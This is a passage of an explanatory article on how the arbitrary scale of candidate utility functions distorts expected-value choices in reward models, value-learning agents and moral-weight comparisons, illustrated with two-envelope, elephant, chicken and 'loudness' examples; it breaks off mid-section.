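# Priors over the Scale of Unknown Utility Functions in Reward Models and Value-Learning Agents

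## What a utility scale is and why swapping can look profitable

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that, of two gambles, an agent prefers the one with the higher expected value. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe choice under risk, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to describe what a machine should pursue. An agent's preferences do not determine how large the numbers are, because multiplying them all by ten, or by any other positive factor, leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. This factor is the function's scale, and an agent with a single known utility function can ignore it.

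An agent that does not know which utility function is right has to weigh several candidates against each other, and the result depends on each candidate's scale, meaning how large its numbers are. Someone must therefore choose the scales or assign probabilities to them. A careless choice leads to the swap paradox, in which expected-value reasoning recommends exchanging A for B and, by the same steps, B for A. The problem particularly concerns reward models, which are trained functions that score outputs or behaviour, and value-learning agents, which hold probabilities over utility functions, update them on evidence and act on the result.

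### A single utility function

Suppose a traveller has to get home tonight. A slow bus will certainly get her there. A fast train involves a tight connection, which she will make with probability 0.7. If she misses it, she is stranded until morning. Her utility function assigns 10 to the fast journey, 6 to the bus and 0 to being stranded. The train's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than the bus's 6, so she takes the train. The table shows the same calculation after doubling every value and after adding 5 to every value.

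| | Original | Doubled | Plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast journey | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Bus | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Stranded | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected value of taking the train | 7 | 14 | 12 |
| Train minus bus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

She takes the train in all three columns. Her choice between any two gambles would also stay the same, because the expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b. The offset b cancels when she compares two options, and the factor a multiplies the difference between them, which keeps its sign as long as a is positive.

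Other changes can alter her choice, even some that keep the outcomes in the same order. Squaring the original values gives 100, 36 and 0. If the chance of making the connection falls to 0.5, the bus has the higher expected value under the original function (6 against 5), but the train does under the squared one (50 against 36). Her preferences do fix the ratio between differences in value. The bus lies 60 per cent of the way from being stranded to the fast journey, so she would be indifferent between the bus and the train if the connection worked exactly 60 per cent of the time. An observer could in principle find that out by offering her trains with different odds of making the connection. No such experiment would show whether the bus is worth 6 or 12, because that depends on the choice of unit, meaning the difference in value that counts as 1, and on which outcome is called zero.

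### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Engineers who train language models rarely write down a utility function. They estimate something like one from human judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The engineers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number, called the reward, and train it to predict the annotators' choices. A later stage trains the language model to favour responses with high reward.

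The link between reward and choice is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from a statistics paper of 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

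In one of the survey's examples, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. If a reward model gives the two answers 1 and 3 (illustrative values), the formula puts the probability of that preference at σ(2), or about 0.88. Adding 5 to both rewards gives 6 and 8, and the probability is still 0.88. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, so practitioners either impose a normalising constraint or interpret the rewards only as relative. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit, since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

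Doubling the rewards to 2 and 6 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the predicted chance to σ(4), about 0.98. Under this formula, the size of a reward gap corresponds to how reliably annotators choose the better response, which can be observed. Gaps in the traveller's utility function had no observable counterpart. The formula does not settle whether annotators' reliability measures how much they care or only how consistently they answer.

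### An agent with many candidate utility functions

A reward model is normally a single function that is used as the training goal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that keeps many possible utility functions. He argued that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise expected reward, that this goal does not match human goals, and that a very capable reinforcement learner would often work at cross-purposes to people. He instead defined value learners, which can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function if their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. In the passage quoted in LessWrong's *Value Learning*, the designer gives the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, conditional on the agent's interaction history (the record of its actions and observations).

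The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h).

Here h is a complete interaction history up to some future time, and U ranges over the utility functions in the pool. For each history that might follow from the action, the agent works out how probable each utility function would be given that history, and averages the utilities using those probabilities as weights. It then averages the results over histories. If no evidence about values will arrive before the outcome, the formula reduces to the sum, over the pool, of each utility function's probability times the action's expected utility under that function.

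The inner sum uses the probabilities that the agent would hold after the history in question. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on how Dewey's agent behaves, shows why with an example. A drone has a sandwich to deliver and thinks its owner is equally likely to want it at home or at work, but it can find out which before it delivers. Suppose that delivery to the right place is worth 1 and that finding out first subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges the plan to find out by its present probabilities, delivery to either place is worth 0.5, so the plan scores 0.4. If it uses the probabilities it will have after finding out, the plan scores 0.9, because it will then know where to go.

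A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the candidate utility functions before it sees the evidence, and a posterior is the set it assigns afterwards. The agent calculates the posterior by multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that candidate, then rescaling the results. A prior is proper if its probabilities sum to one. These definitions also apply to later versions of the idea, such as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which gives an agent a prior over a class of utility functions and has it use observed rewards as evidence. Its example is a chess agent that starts without knowing which board positions are valuable and infers this from the rewards it receives.

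### What happens when one candidate doubles

In a variant of the traveller example, a booking assistant chooses for her, and the train connection is now certain to work. The assistant does not know whether she cares about time or money, and it gives each possibility a probability of one half. If she cares about time, the train is worth 10 and the bus 6. If she cares about money, the train is worth 2 and the bus 5.

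| | Time (probability ½) | Money (probability ½) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, as given | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Bus, as given | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Train, money values plus 5 | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Bus, money values plus 5 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Train, money values doubled | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Bus, money values doubled | 6 | 10 | 8 |

With the values as given, the assistant books the train, which is better by 4 under the time function, while the bus is better by 3 under the money function. Adding 5 to the money function raises both totals by 2.5, so the assistant still books the train. Multiplying the money function by more than 4/3 makes it book the bus. Doubling the function is therefore enough to change the booking, although a traveller who cared only about money would make the same choices either way. Doubling the money function has the same effect on the assistant's choices as changing the probabilities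 from one half each to one third for time and two thirds for money.

Stuart Armstrong gives the formal reason in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on agents that are uncertain about their own utility function. The post grew out of joint work with Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Will MacAskill. An agent's preferences determine a class of functions, each a rescaled and shifted copy of the others. One cannot add two classes as one would add two functions, because the sum depends on which member someone picks from each. Shifting a member only shifts the sum, but rescaling a member usually produces a sum that belongs to a different class.

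The choice of unit can change a comparison enormously. *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* (Chris_Leong, 2019) asked whether an agent could treat one kind of uncertainty as the other. Scott Garrabrant replied with an example of two equally probable hypotheses. Under the first, a human life and a chicken life have equal value, and under the second, a human life is worth a million times more. If a human life counts as 1 under both hypotheses, a chicken's life averages slightly more than one half, so a human life comes out about twice as valuable. If a chicken's life counts as 1 under both, a human life averages about 500,000. The probabilities and preferences are the same in both calculations. Another participant suggested asking how much money one would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis, and Garrabrant answered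 that this only makes the dollar the unit. Using dollars would settle the question for someone with reason to think a dollar matters equally under both hypotheses, but that is an extra assumption that neither set of preferences contains.

### The two envelopes

The human and chicken numbers have the same structure as an older puzzle. Someone puts a sum of money in one envelope and twice that sum in another, shuffles them, and hands you one. Before opening it, you may exchange it for the other. If yours holds an amount A, the other holds either 2A or A/2, each with probability one half, so its expected value seems to be ½ × 2A + ½ × A/2 = 1.25A. Apparently you should swap. But if you had been handed the other envelope, the same reasoning would have led you to swap it for this one.

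The puzzle goes back at least to 1943, when the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik wrote about two men who wager their neckties. The economist Barry Nalebuff published the two-envelope version in the late 1980s, and Martin Gardner independently included it in a 1989 book. Philosophers and statisticians have argued ever since about where the reasoning goes wrong.

In the basic version, the faulty step is easy to find once the envelopes contain actual sums. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, uses $50 and $100. Envelope B holds 2A only when A is $50, and A/2 only when A is $100. Its expected value is therefore ½ × $100 + ½ × $50 = $75, the same as that of the envelope in hand. The error in the argument for swapping is to add the 2A and A/2 terms as though A were the same amount in both.

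A defender of the argument might say that A was never meant as an amount. It was meant as a unit, so that B contains 1.25 A's on average. Ackermans grants the arithmetic here. The ratio of B to A really does average 1.25, as does the ratio of A to B. The error on this reading lies in choosing an envelope by its average ratio when the unit is itself worth $50 in one case and $100 in the other. If the unit is instead the total in both envelopes, $150 in either case, each envelope averages one half and the apparent gain from swapping disappears. (Some priors over the amounts bring the trouble back in a form that this repair does not reach.)

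An agent that doesn't know the scale of its utility function seems to face the same puzzle. Suppose it holds option A, can exchange it for option B, and gives equal probability to two utility functions. B is worth twice as much as A under the first function and half as much under the second. The designer still has to choose the scale of each function, and there are two obvious ways to do it.

| | First function | Second function | Average |
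|---|---|---|---|
| A counts as 1: value of A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A counts as 1: value of B | 2 | ½ | 1.25 |
| B counts as 1: value of A | ½ | 2 | 1.25 |
| B counts as 1: value of B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent always uses the option it holds as the unit, it will pay to exchange A for B and then pay again to exchange B for A. The designer gets from the upper half of the table to the lower half by halving the first function and doubling the second. Each rescaling is harmless when that function is considered alone, as it was for the traveller.

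Brian Tomasik made this comparison in his Reducing Suffering essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, using a choice between sparing one human or two elephants from pain. He argued that the problem has no solution when the uncertainty is between different utility functions, because multiplying either function by a large enough number lets it determine the choice, and no multiplier is the right one. Garrabrant took the milder position that an agent can treat uncertainty about utility like any other uncertainty, "but you have to make this normalization choice." In the original problem the envelopes contain dollars, so anyone confused by the letter A can compare the amounts in dollars instead. It is an open question whether the agent has a similar common unit, and whether a prior over the scales could replace one if it doesn't.

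## Deciding whether an amount or an exchange rate is unknown

Whether an agent has a common unit, such as the dollar for someone holding an envelope of money, depends on what it doesn't know. If it doesn't know an amount, it is unsure how much of some quantity each option will produce, but the quantity has a fixed unit and the goal is the same in every possibility. The agent can then calculate expected values once it has probabilities for the amounts. If it doesn't know an exchange rate, it is unsure how much one unit of one candidate utility function counts against one unit of another, and it can't calculate expected values across those functions until someone supplies the rate.

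If the booking assistant knows that the traveller wants to save time but not whether the train takes forty minutes or ninety, it lacks an amount, which it can look up in a timetable. If it doesn't know whether she cares about time or money, it lacks an exchange rate between minutes and pounds, which no timetable gives. Evidence about her might eventually show which she cares about, but until then the assistant has to weigh one against the other. The two problems can look identical, since either might lead a designer to write that B is worth twice as much as A or half as much, with equal probability. To tell them apart, the designer can hold the goal fixed and check whether a measurement of the world would supply the missing number.

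### The two elephants

In the case from Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay, one human and two elephants are about to suffer a temporary pain. One button spares the human, another spares both elephants, and you can press only one. Tomasik assumed that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human, based on estimates of 23 billion and 85 billion. (He later noted that the elephant figure was wrong and that a better one is 257 billion, with 98 per cent of them in the cerebellum, but he kept the old figure so that the example would still work.) You give probability one half to the view that every animal's pain counts equally, and one half to the view that pain counts in proportion to brain size.

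Suppose sparing the human is worth 1. If all animals count equally, sparing two elephants is worth 2. If brain size matters, each elephant counts for ¼, so sparing two is worth ½. Giving each view a probability of ½, the expected value of sparing the elephants is ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25, which is higher than the value of sparing the human.

Now suppose you plan to spare the two elephants and count that as 1. If all animals count equally, sparing the human is worth ½. If brain size matters, the human counts four times as much as each elephant, so sparing the human is worth 2. The average is again 1.25, so you should switch back to sparing the human.

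### One utility function

Tomasik also gave a version that has an answer. A single utility function u measures pleasure by the number of neurons that fire per second in precisely specified parts of the brain. You can create either one happy human or two happy elephants, who will exist for a minute and then painlessly disappear. Scientists have studied human brains in detail, so you know that u(human) = 1. They know less about elephant brains, and you think the two elephants' combined utility is equally likely to be ½ or 2.

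The elephants' expected total is 1.25 and the human's is 1, so creating the elephants is better. Switching from the human to the elephants changes expected utility by ½ × (0.5 − 1) + ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.25, and switching back changes it by −0.25, so only the first switch is worth making. Yet the ratios are the same as in the case with the buttons. The elephants have either twice the human's value or half of it, so the elephant-to-human ratio and its inverse both average 1.25.

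You can't decide whom to create from those ratios alone. Suppose scientists had instead studied elephants in detail and found that the pair's pleasure totals 2, while the human's could be 1 or 4 with equal probability. The elephants still have either twice the human's pleasure or half of it. But the human's expected pleasure is now 2.5, compared with the elephants' 2, so you should create the human. The two situations differ in their firing rates, which a scientist could measure.

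Ackermans gives a condition under which averaging ratios is safe. Let A and B be the utilities of two options and let Z be the unit. Divide the possibilities into cases so that A/Z and B/Z each take a single value within each case. If the unit has the same positive expected value z in every case, the option with the higher average ratio also has the higher expected utility. To see why, write aᵢ for the value of A/Z in case i. Then

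E[A] = Σᵢ P(i) × aᵢ × E[Z | i] = z × Σᵢ P(i) × aᵢ = z × E[A/Z],

and the same holds for B. Dividing by Z has therefore shrunk or stretched both expected utilities by the same factor.

In Tomasik's one-function version, the human is worth 1 in either case, so the human is a safe unit. The pair of elephants is worth ½ in one case and 2 in the other, so it fails the condition. A unit meets the condition if its value is constant on average from case to case, even if it isn't perfectly constant. Ackermans remarks that people often do well enough counting in dollars, although they are unsure how much a dollar is worth to them.

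### Two utility functions

Measurement can't settle the case with the buttons in the same way. You could know the firing rate of every neuron in both elephants and the human and still not know whether pain should count by brain size. Tomasik wrote the two views as separate utility functions. Under f₁, two elephants matter half as much as a human, and under f₂ they matter twice as much. He then multiplied f₁ by 1000.

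| | f₁ (probability ½) | f₂ (probability ½) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, as given | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two elephants, as given | ½ | 2 | 1.25 |
| Human, f₁ times 1000 | 1000 | 1 | 500.5 |
| Two elephants, f₁ times 1000 | 500 | 2 | 251 |

Anyone who was sure of f₁ would act the same way on 1000f₁, yet the average now favours the human by about two to one. If f₁ is multiplied by m, the human averages (m + 1)/2 and the elephants average m/4 + 1, so any multiplier above 2 favours the human. Using the elephants as the unit instead of the human doubles f₁ and halves f₂, which has the same effect as setting m to 4 and explains why the result of the button calculation reversed.

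Ackermans's condition does not help here. It tests whether Z has the same expected value in each case, which assumes that A, B and Z are already utilities on one scale. To apply it, you would have to know whether sparing a human is worth as much under f₁ as under f₂, which is the unknown exchange rate.

Tomasik therefore claimed that no solution is free of arbitrary choices. He thought the elephants made this hard to see, because both views are utilitarian and differ only in a number, which tempts people to average the numbers. Few would expect to find the correct exchange rate between utilitarianism and a theory that simply forbids stealing. He saw no right answer to whether a theft should count as −5, −100 or infinitely bad, and he held that there is no right exchange rate between the two views about elephants either. His argument does not depend on what the probabilities mean, because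 they leave the multiplier open on either of two readings. Someone who believes in objective moral facts can read them as the chance that each view is correct, and someone who doesn't can read them as the chance of adopting each view after more thought.

Tomasik therefore warned against averaging a chicken's value relative to a human's across different views. If you think a chicken might matter two thirds as much as a human or one tenth as much, with equal probability, the average is 0.38, but that figure assumes that a human is worth the same on both views. He preferred to imagine the views as factions in a parliament that bargain over how to divide resources.

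The hidden assumption can determine whether a life counts as good. In another of his examples, Jim has a fairly happy childhood, develops cancer at 23 and suffers for months before dying. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim had ten times as much happiness as suffering, and scores the happiness +10 and the suffering −1. A utilitarian who gives extra weight to suffering thinks he had ten times as much suffering as happiness. If the two agree on how much the happiness was worth, the second scores the life +10 and −100, and the average net score, with equal probability on each view, is −40.5. If they agree instead on how bad the suffering was, the second scores it +0.1 and −1, and the average is +4.05.

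The same problem can arise within one person's preferences. Tomasik quotes an example that AlexMennen posted in 2013, in which you prefer C to B and B to A. You think the gap between A and C is equally likely to be two or ten times the gap between A and B. You must choose between B and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of C and an 80 per cent chance of A. If A is set to 0 and B to 1, C is worth 2 or 10, and the lottery has the higher expected value, 1.2 against 1. If A is set to 0 and C to 1, B is worth 0.5 or 0.1, and B has the higher expected value, 0.3 against 0.2.

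Whether an amount or an exchange rate is unknown depends on what the numbers represent. If you want only pleasure, measured on a fixed scale, and have experienced A and B but not C, then the gap between A and B is a known amount. It is therefore the right unit, and you should take the lottery. If you have only two candidate sets of preferences, you need an exchange rate between them.

Very large numbers do not create the problem by themselves. Tomasik has argued that if simple physical processes matter at all, they might matter enormously, because there are so many atoms. He fixes the value of a hydrogen atom relative to a human and then counts the atoms, so the unknown is an amount. The problem appears only when someone averages over different values for the atom. The following table sorts some of these cases.

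| What the agent doesn't know | What it needs before it can average |
|---|---|
| How long the train takes | Probabilities for the journey time |
| How fast an elephant's pleasure neurons fire | Probabilities for the firing rate |
| How many atoms there are, each counting a fixed amount | Probabilities for the number of atoms |
| Whether the traveller cares about time or money | Probabilities, and a rate between time and money |
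| Whether pain counts by brain size | Probabilities, and a rate between the two views |

Many real problems involve both an unknown amount and an unknown exchange rate. We may not know whether a chicken is conscious, and Tomasik accepted using probabilities for this question to the extent that it is empirical. People who agree that a chicken is conscious may still disagree about how much it should count.

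### Human experience as the unit

Some people believe that comparisons between species do have a natural unit. In the thread that Chris_Leong started, one commenter responded to Garrabrant's point about dollars by saying that the real unit was "my pleasure and pain as a common currency". The commenter added that choosing chickens as the unit would not be equivalent, because a count of dead chickens is not itself an experience.

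MichaelStJules (2024) built a full argument on a similar idea in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. He credited the philosophers Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver with the idea of treating the problem as ordinary uncertainty, relative to what people experience directly. The problem matters for the Moral Weight Project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which estimates how much welfare animals of different species can have. Until about December 2023, MichaelStJules was very sceptical of such comparisons between species because of the two-envelopes problem.

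He began with a dilemma that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described in 2018. Suppose that a chicken counts for either 1 per cent as much as a human or nothing, with equal probability. If the unit of value is one human, a chicken counts for 0.5 per cent on average, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is better than one that helps 1,000 humans. If the unit is one chicken, a human counts for either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them. The astronomical number dominates the average, so the money should go to humans.

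MichaelStJules argued for using the human as the unit. People know how bad pain is from feeling it, and learning more about its causes doesn't normally change their minds. Nobody would decide that a broken leg mattered less after learning that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and not 100 billion. Theories of consciousness are attempts to explain this familiar experience, and they differ on which other creatures have something like it. He compared this to discovering that ice is water, which doesn't change the value of a glass of water but means there is more water in the world than people thought. The chicken makes a poor unit because people understand its suffering only by comparison with their own, and if there is any chance that its suffering counts for nothing, the calculation may divide by zero.

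On this view, you should spare the elephants, because the human's pain is worth 1 in both cases and the elephants' pain averages 1.25. The argument turns Tomasik's two functions into one by treating brain size as evidence about how much of a familiar kind of pain an elephant has. But Tomasik was treating brain size as a question about what to value. If someone agrees with him and thinks that size matters in its own right, however the pain feels, being sure how pain feels doesn't give them a common unit.

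The October 2024 post *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* makes the same dependence explicit. A reader who decides that a human life has roughly the same value on every plausible moral view can then multiply by the number of animals, but the post adds that "many of us do not feel that way".

MichaelStJules accepted that human experience contains more than one possible unit. Suppose an unpleasant feeling matters either twice as much as some frustrated preference or half as much, with equal probability. Then each has an expected importance of 1.25 when the other is the unit, so the problem arises even without comparing humans with other animals. He proposed doing the whole calculation separately for each human reference point, then combining the results by a method that doesn't compare the units, such as a moral parliament. Some conclusions hold for every reference point. Let H and C be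 the uncertain, nonnegative weights of a human and a chicken in any one of these units. Suppose that for every level x, C is at least half as likely to reach x/100 as H is to reach x. The expected value of a nonnegative quantity is the integral of its probability of reaching each level, so E[C] is at least ½ × 1/100 × E[H] = 0.005 E[H].

He was less confident about theories that locate value in different things. Some people hold that only those who exist, or will exist whatever we do, can have a claim on us, while others want as much total welfare as possible. The two views may not be meant to explain the same facts, and an experience that everyone recognises would not give us an exchange rate between them.

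### The same argument from the other side

Unlike chickens, another intelligent species could object to using human experience as the unit of measurement. MichaelStJules imagined aliens with a counterpart of suffering that may differ from ours. Suppose humans and aliens agree on all the probabilities, and alien suffering is equally likely to be twice or half as important as human suffering. Humans who measure from their own experience then give the aliens an expected weight of 1.25 against their own 1, and aliens who measure from theirs give humans 1.25, so each species gives the other more weight than itself.

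He didn't regard this as a serious defect. Neither species can know what the other's experience is like, so they have different evidence, and they can trade if they end up working against each other. A commenter on *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* objected that an agent who didn't yet know which species it belonged to could predict that it would end up making sacrifices to benefit the other species, whichever one it turned out to be. The commenter gave the example of two charity workers who both think that bednets are equally likely to be twice as good as deworming pills or half as good. One studies bednets, the other studies deworming, and each becomes 10 per cent more effective in their own field. Once the first knows how good bednets are, deworming seems 1.25 times as good in expectation, which outweighs the advantage of expertise. The second reasons the same way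 about bednets, so they swap jobs and the same work gets done less effectively.

The commenter's remedy was to choose a prior over the value of a given kind of experience before anyone has had it. Similarly, someone who opens an envelope and finds $100 should ask how likely such sums were to begin with, and may then no longer think the other envelope is equally likely to hold $50 or $200. MichaelStJules doubted that anyone could choose the common scale and its prior without making an arbitrary assumption. The exchange shows that one species can use the human unit to make consistent choices, but two species may still choose differently, even when they share every probability and an impartial concern for welfare.

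Another commenter on the same post questioned whether direct experience fixes the unit even for humans. A robot that feels nothing could work out by interviewing people that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe, but it wouldn't be surprised to learn from God that a stubbed toe was worth either −1 or −0.001 on the true scale of welfare. The commenter thought that theories of welfare are like the robot because they give ratios but not the overall scale. On this view, stubbing your own toe doesn't establish that a stubbed toe is equally bad under two theories. If welfare is proportional to the number of neurons on one theory and to its square on another, there may be reason to think that a human has far more welfare on the second. MichaelStJules agreed about the robot but argued that humans are in a different position because they can understand all value in relation to their own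 experiences.

The commenter's arithmetic is useful whichever of them is right. Give probability 0.9 to a theory on which a chicken has one ten-billionth of a human's welfare, and 0.1 to a theory on which it has one hundredth. The average ratio of chicken to human is about 0.001. The average ratio of human to chicken ought then to be about 1,000, but it comes out at about 9 billion. The mismatch arises because the first calculation holds the human's welfare equal across the theories and the second holds the chicken's equal. If human welfare really is equal on both, a chicken has 100 million times as much welfare on the second theory as on the first. With that factor included, the chicken-based calculation becomes

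(0.9 × 10¹⁰ + 0.1 × 10⁸ × 100) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 10⁸) ≈ 1,000.

The two directions now agree, but they would also agree at any other rate between the theories. Their agreement therefore shows only that the calculation used one rate throughout, not that the rate is right. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* wrote that whatever valuation someone uses across possible worlds, "it must be explicitly stated, and hopefully justified".

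### Probability times scale

Even if a designer states the exchange rate, the agent's behaviour does not distinguish that rate from the agent's probabilities. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) proved this in *Loudness*, a short note on a problem from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They considered a powerful AI system that is meant to do what humanity would want after more thought, but is unsure what that is. They assumed that the right preferences, whatever they are, satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, consistency conditions that guarantee that some utility function represents them.

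Let m stand for a candidate set of preferences, pₘ for its probability and uₘ for a utility function that represents it. Let s be a strategy. This is a complete plan, which may include asking people questions first and acting on the answers. Write Eₘ for the average over the possible worlds in which m is right. The agent's expected utility is

EU(s) = Σₘ pₘ × Eₘ[uₘ(s)].

Call the lowest value of uₘ over all outcomes bₘ, and the difference between its highest and lowest values aₘ. Then uₘ = aₘvₘ + bₘ, where vₘ is a version of the same function that runs from 0 to 1. (If a candidate is indifferent between all outcomes, aₘ is zero and vₘ can be zero everywhere.) Putting this into the formula gives

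EU(s) = Σₘ pₘaₘ × Eₘ[vₘ(s)] + Σₘ pₘbₘ.

The second sum is the same for every strategy, because the agent's actions can change the outcome but not which preferences are right. It can't affect the choice, so the agent may drop it. Dividing the first sum by the total of all the products pₘaₘ doesn't change the ranking of strategies either, provided that at least one candidate with positive probability cares about something. The agent therefore chooses the strategy with the highest value of

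Σₘ Lₘ × Eₘ[vₘ(s)], where Lₘ = pₘaₘ / Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ.

Lₘ is the loudness of candidate m. Every function that represents the same preferences has the same vₘ, so the designer's choice of scale affects the decision only through loudness. The candidate's probability also affects the decision only through loudness, so doubling the booking assistant's money function had the same effect as changing the assistant's probabilities. With n candidates, the designer chooses n − 1 independent probabilities and n − 1 relative scales, but only the n − 1 relative loudnesses affect what the agent does. Changing m's loudness multiplies the weight of every world in which m is right by the same factor, so it doesn't change how probable those worlds are relative to each other.

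Loudnesses are non-negative and sum to one, like probabilities, but Fallenstein and Stiennon deny that they measure belief, because their values depend on how the functions are standardised. In the booking example, suppose the assistant gives the time and money functions equal probability. With the original scores, the train gets 10 for time and 2 for money, and the bus gets 6 and 5. A third option, staying at home, scores 0 on both. If each function is standardised to run from 0 to 1 over all three outcomes, the original ranges are 10 and 5, and time has a loudness of 2/3. If each is instead standardised so that the gap between train and bus is 1, the original gaps are 4 and 3, and time has a loudness of 4/7. The assistant books the train in both cases, and its probability that the traveller cares about time remains one half. Doubling the money function would also change both loudness figures,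 even though nobody had learned anything about the traveller.

A designer might want to specify probability and loudness separately, since probabilities have a meaning that loudness lacks. Fallenstein and Stiennon agree that this would help if people had intuitions about both. They think people clearly have intuitions about how probable a hypothesis is, but much less clearly about which utility function should represent it, since that requires saying how strong one morality's preferences are compared with another's. MacAskill argued in his 2014 thesis that such comparisons often have a basis, but Fallenstein and Stiennon reply that it is far from clear that they always do.

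The problem is harder when an agent is learning what someone else wants. A person torn between two moral views may feel that more is at stake on one of them. But an agent that studies another agent's choices uses a utility function only because those choices are consistent enough for one to describe them. If one hypothesis is that the other agent wants tea and another is that it wants coffee, this description doesn't determine how strong one desire is relative to the other. A machine that learns about people only from their choices is in much the same position as the robot that feels nothing, and it can't use MichaelStJules's appeal to direct experience unless its designers supply a unit. The way people choose may contain more information than their preferences alone, as the Bradley-Terry formula suggests. Fallenstein and Stiennon conclude that without some extra information of this kind,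 the designer may as well choose the loudnesses directly.

### Three options

A small example shows when the missing rate matters. An agent has two equally probable utility functions and three options, A, B and C. The first function assigns them utilities of 0, 1 and 0.7. The second assigns them k, 0 and 0.7k, where k > 0 sets its scale. B is best under the first function, A is best under the second, and C is a good compromise. The expected utilities are k/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0.35 + 0.35k for C.

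| k | A | B | C | Best option | Loudness of the second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | B | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | C | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | A | 5/6 |

Each function ranges from 0 to 1 when k is 1, so the second function's loudness is L = k/(1 + k). Dividing the three expected utilities by their common factor, (1 + k)/2, gives L for A, 1 − L for B and 0.7 for C. The agent therefore chooses A when L is above 0.7, B when L is below 0.3, and C when L is between 0.3 and 0.7.

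In general, if the second function has probability p, its loudness is pk/(1 − p + pk). An agent with p = ½ and k = 5 has the same loudness, 5/6, as one with p = 5/6 and k = 1, and both choose A. An observer who saw only that choice couldn't tell whether the agent was nearly sure of the second function or had given it large numbers. To find out, a reviewer would have to inspect the agent's probabilities and the functions as their designer wrote them.

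At equal probabilities, a loudness between 0.3 and 0.7 corresponds to a k between 3/7 and 7/3. A designer who is sure that k lies in this range can recommend C without settling the exchange rate, even though the largest value in the range is more than five times the smallest. If k lies outside the range, the outcome depends on the rate.

If a designer can't settle the exchange rate k and averages over its possible values, the agent's choice can depend on which function the designer holds fixed. Suppose k is equally likely to be 5 or 0.2, independently of which function is right. If the designer leaves the first function at scale 1 and multiplies the second by k, the mean multiplier is 2.6. A then has an expected utility of 1.3, B 0.5 and C 1.26, so the agent chooses A. The designer could equally have left the second function at scale 1 and multiplied the first by 1/k, which describes the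 same two rates. The mean of 1/k is also 2.6, but now B has an expected utility of 1.3, A 0.5 and C 1.26, so the agent chooses B. The agent's preferences under each hypothesis and the probabilities for the exchange rate are the same in both cases.

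## Finding out what choices reveal about scale

A designer who doesn't want to assume the scale of an agent's utility functions can try to learn it from data, usually people's choices. What these choices reveal about scale depends on whether people make errors and whether they compare options only with each other or also with a fixed standard.

### Choices without errors

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with three outcomes. A safe action yields 0, and a risky action leads with equal probability to a win or to a loss of 10. The risky action is better than the safe one if the win is worth 11 (expected value 0.5) but worse if the win is worth 9 (expected value −0.5). In both cases, a person who never makes mistakes prefers the win to safety and safety to the loss, so her comparisons between outcomes give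 only their order, which doesn't show which action she would want.

Choices between gambles also reveal ratios of differences, as they did for the traveller. If this person is indifferent between the two actions when the chance of winning is 10/21, winning must raise her utility 1.1 times as much as losing lowers it, because the chance of losing is 1.1 times the chance of winning. Values of 11 and 10 fit this result, and so do 22 and 20. Since no gamble can distinguish these two scales, a value-learning agent assigns the same probability to her choices under both, and its relative confidence in them stays the same as in its prior.

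Longer pieces of behaviour don't reveal the scale of a reward function. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) covers people who compare unfinished courses of action by adding the reward so far to the value they expect afterwards. If they make no errors, their comparisons determine the reward function only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.

Adding 5 to the utility of every complete outcome leaves an agent's choices unchanged. If a task can end early, though, adding 5 to the reward for every step can change them, because longer courses of action gain more. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that loses 1 for each step it takes before reaching a goal. If its designers add 2 to every step's reward, it gains 1 per step and does best by avoiding the goal for ever. If annotators compare clips of equal length and judge each by its total reward, their choices can't reveal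 this constant, because it adds the same amount to both clips.

### Choices with errors

Real people are inconsistent, and their inconsistency contains information about the size of differences. To use it, add a choice precision β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (U(A) − U(B))).

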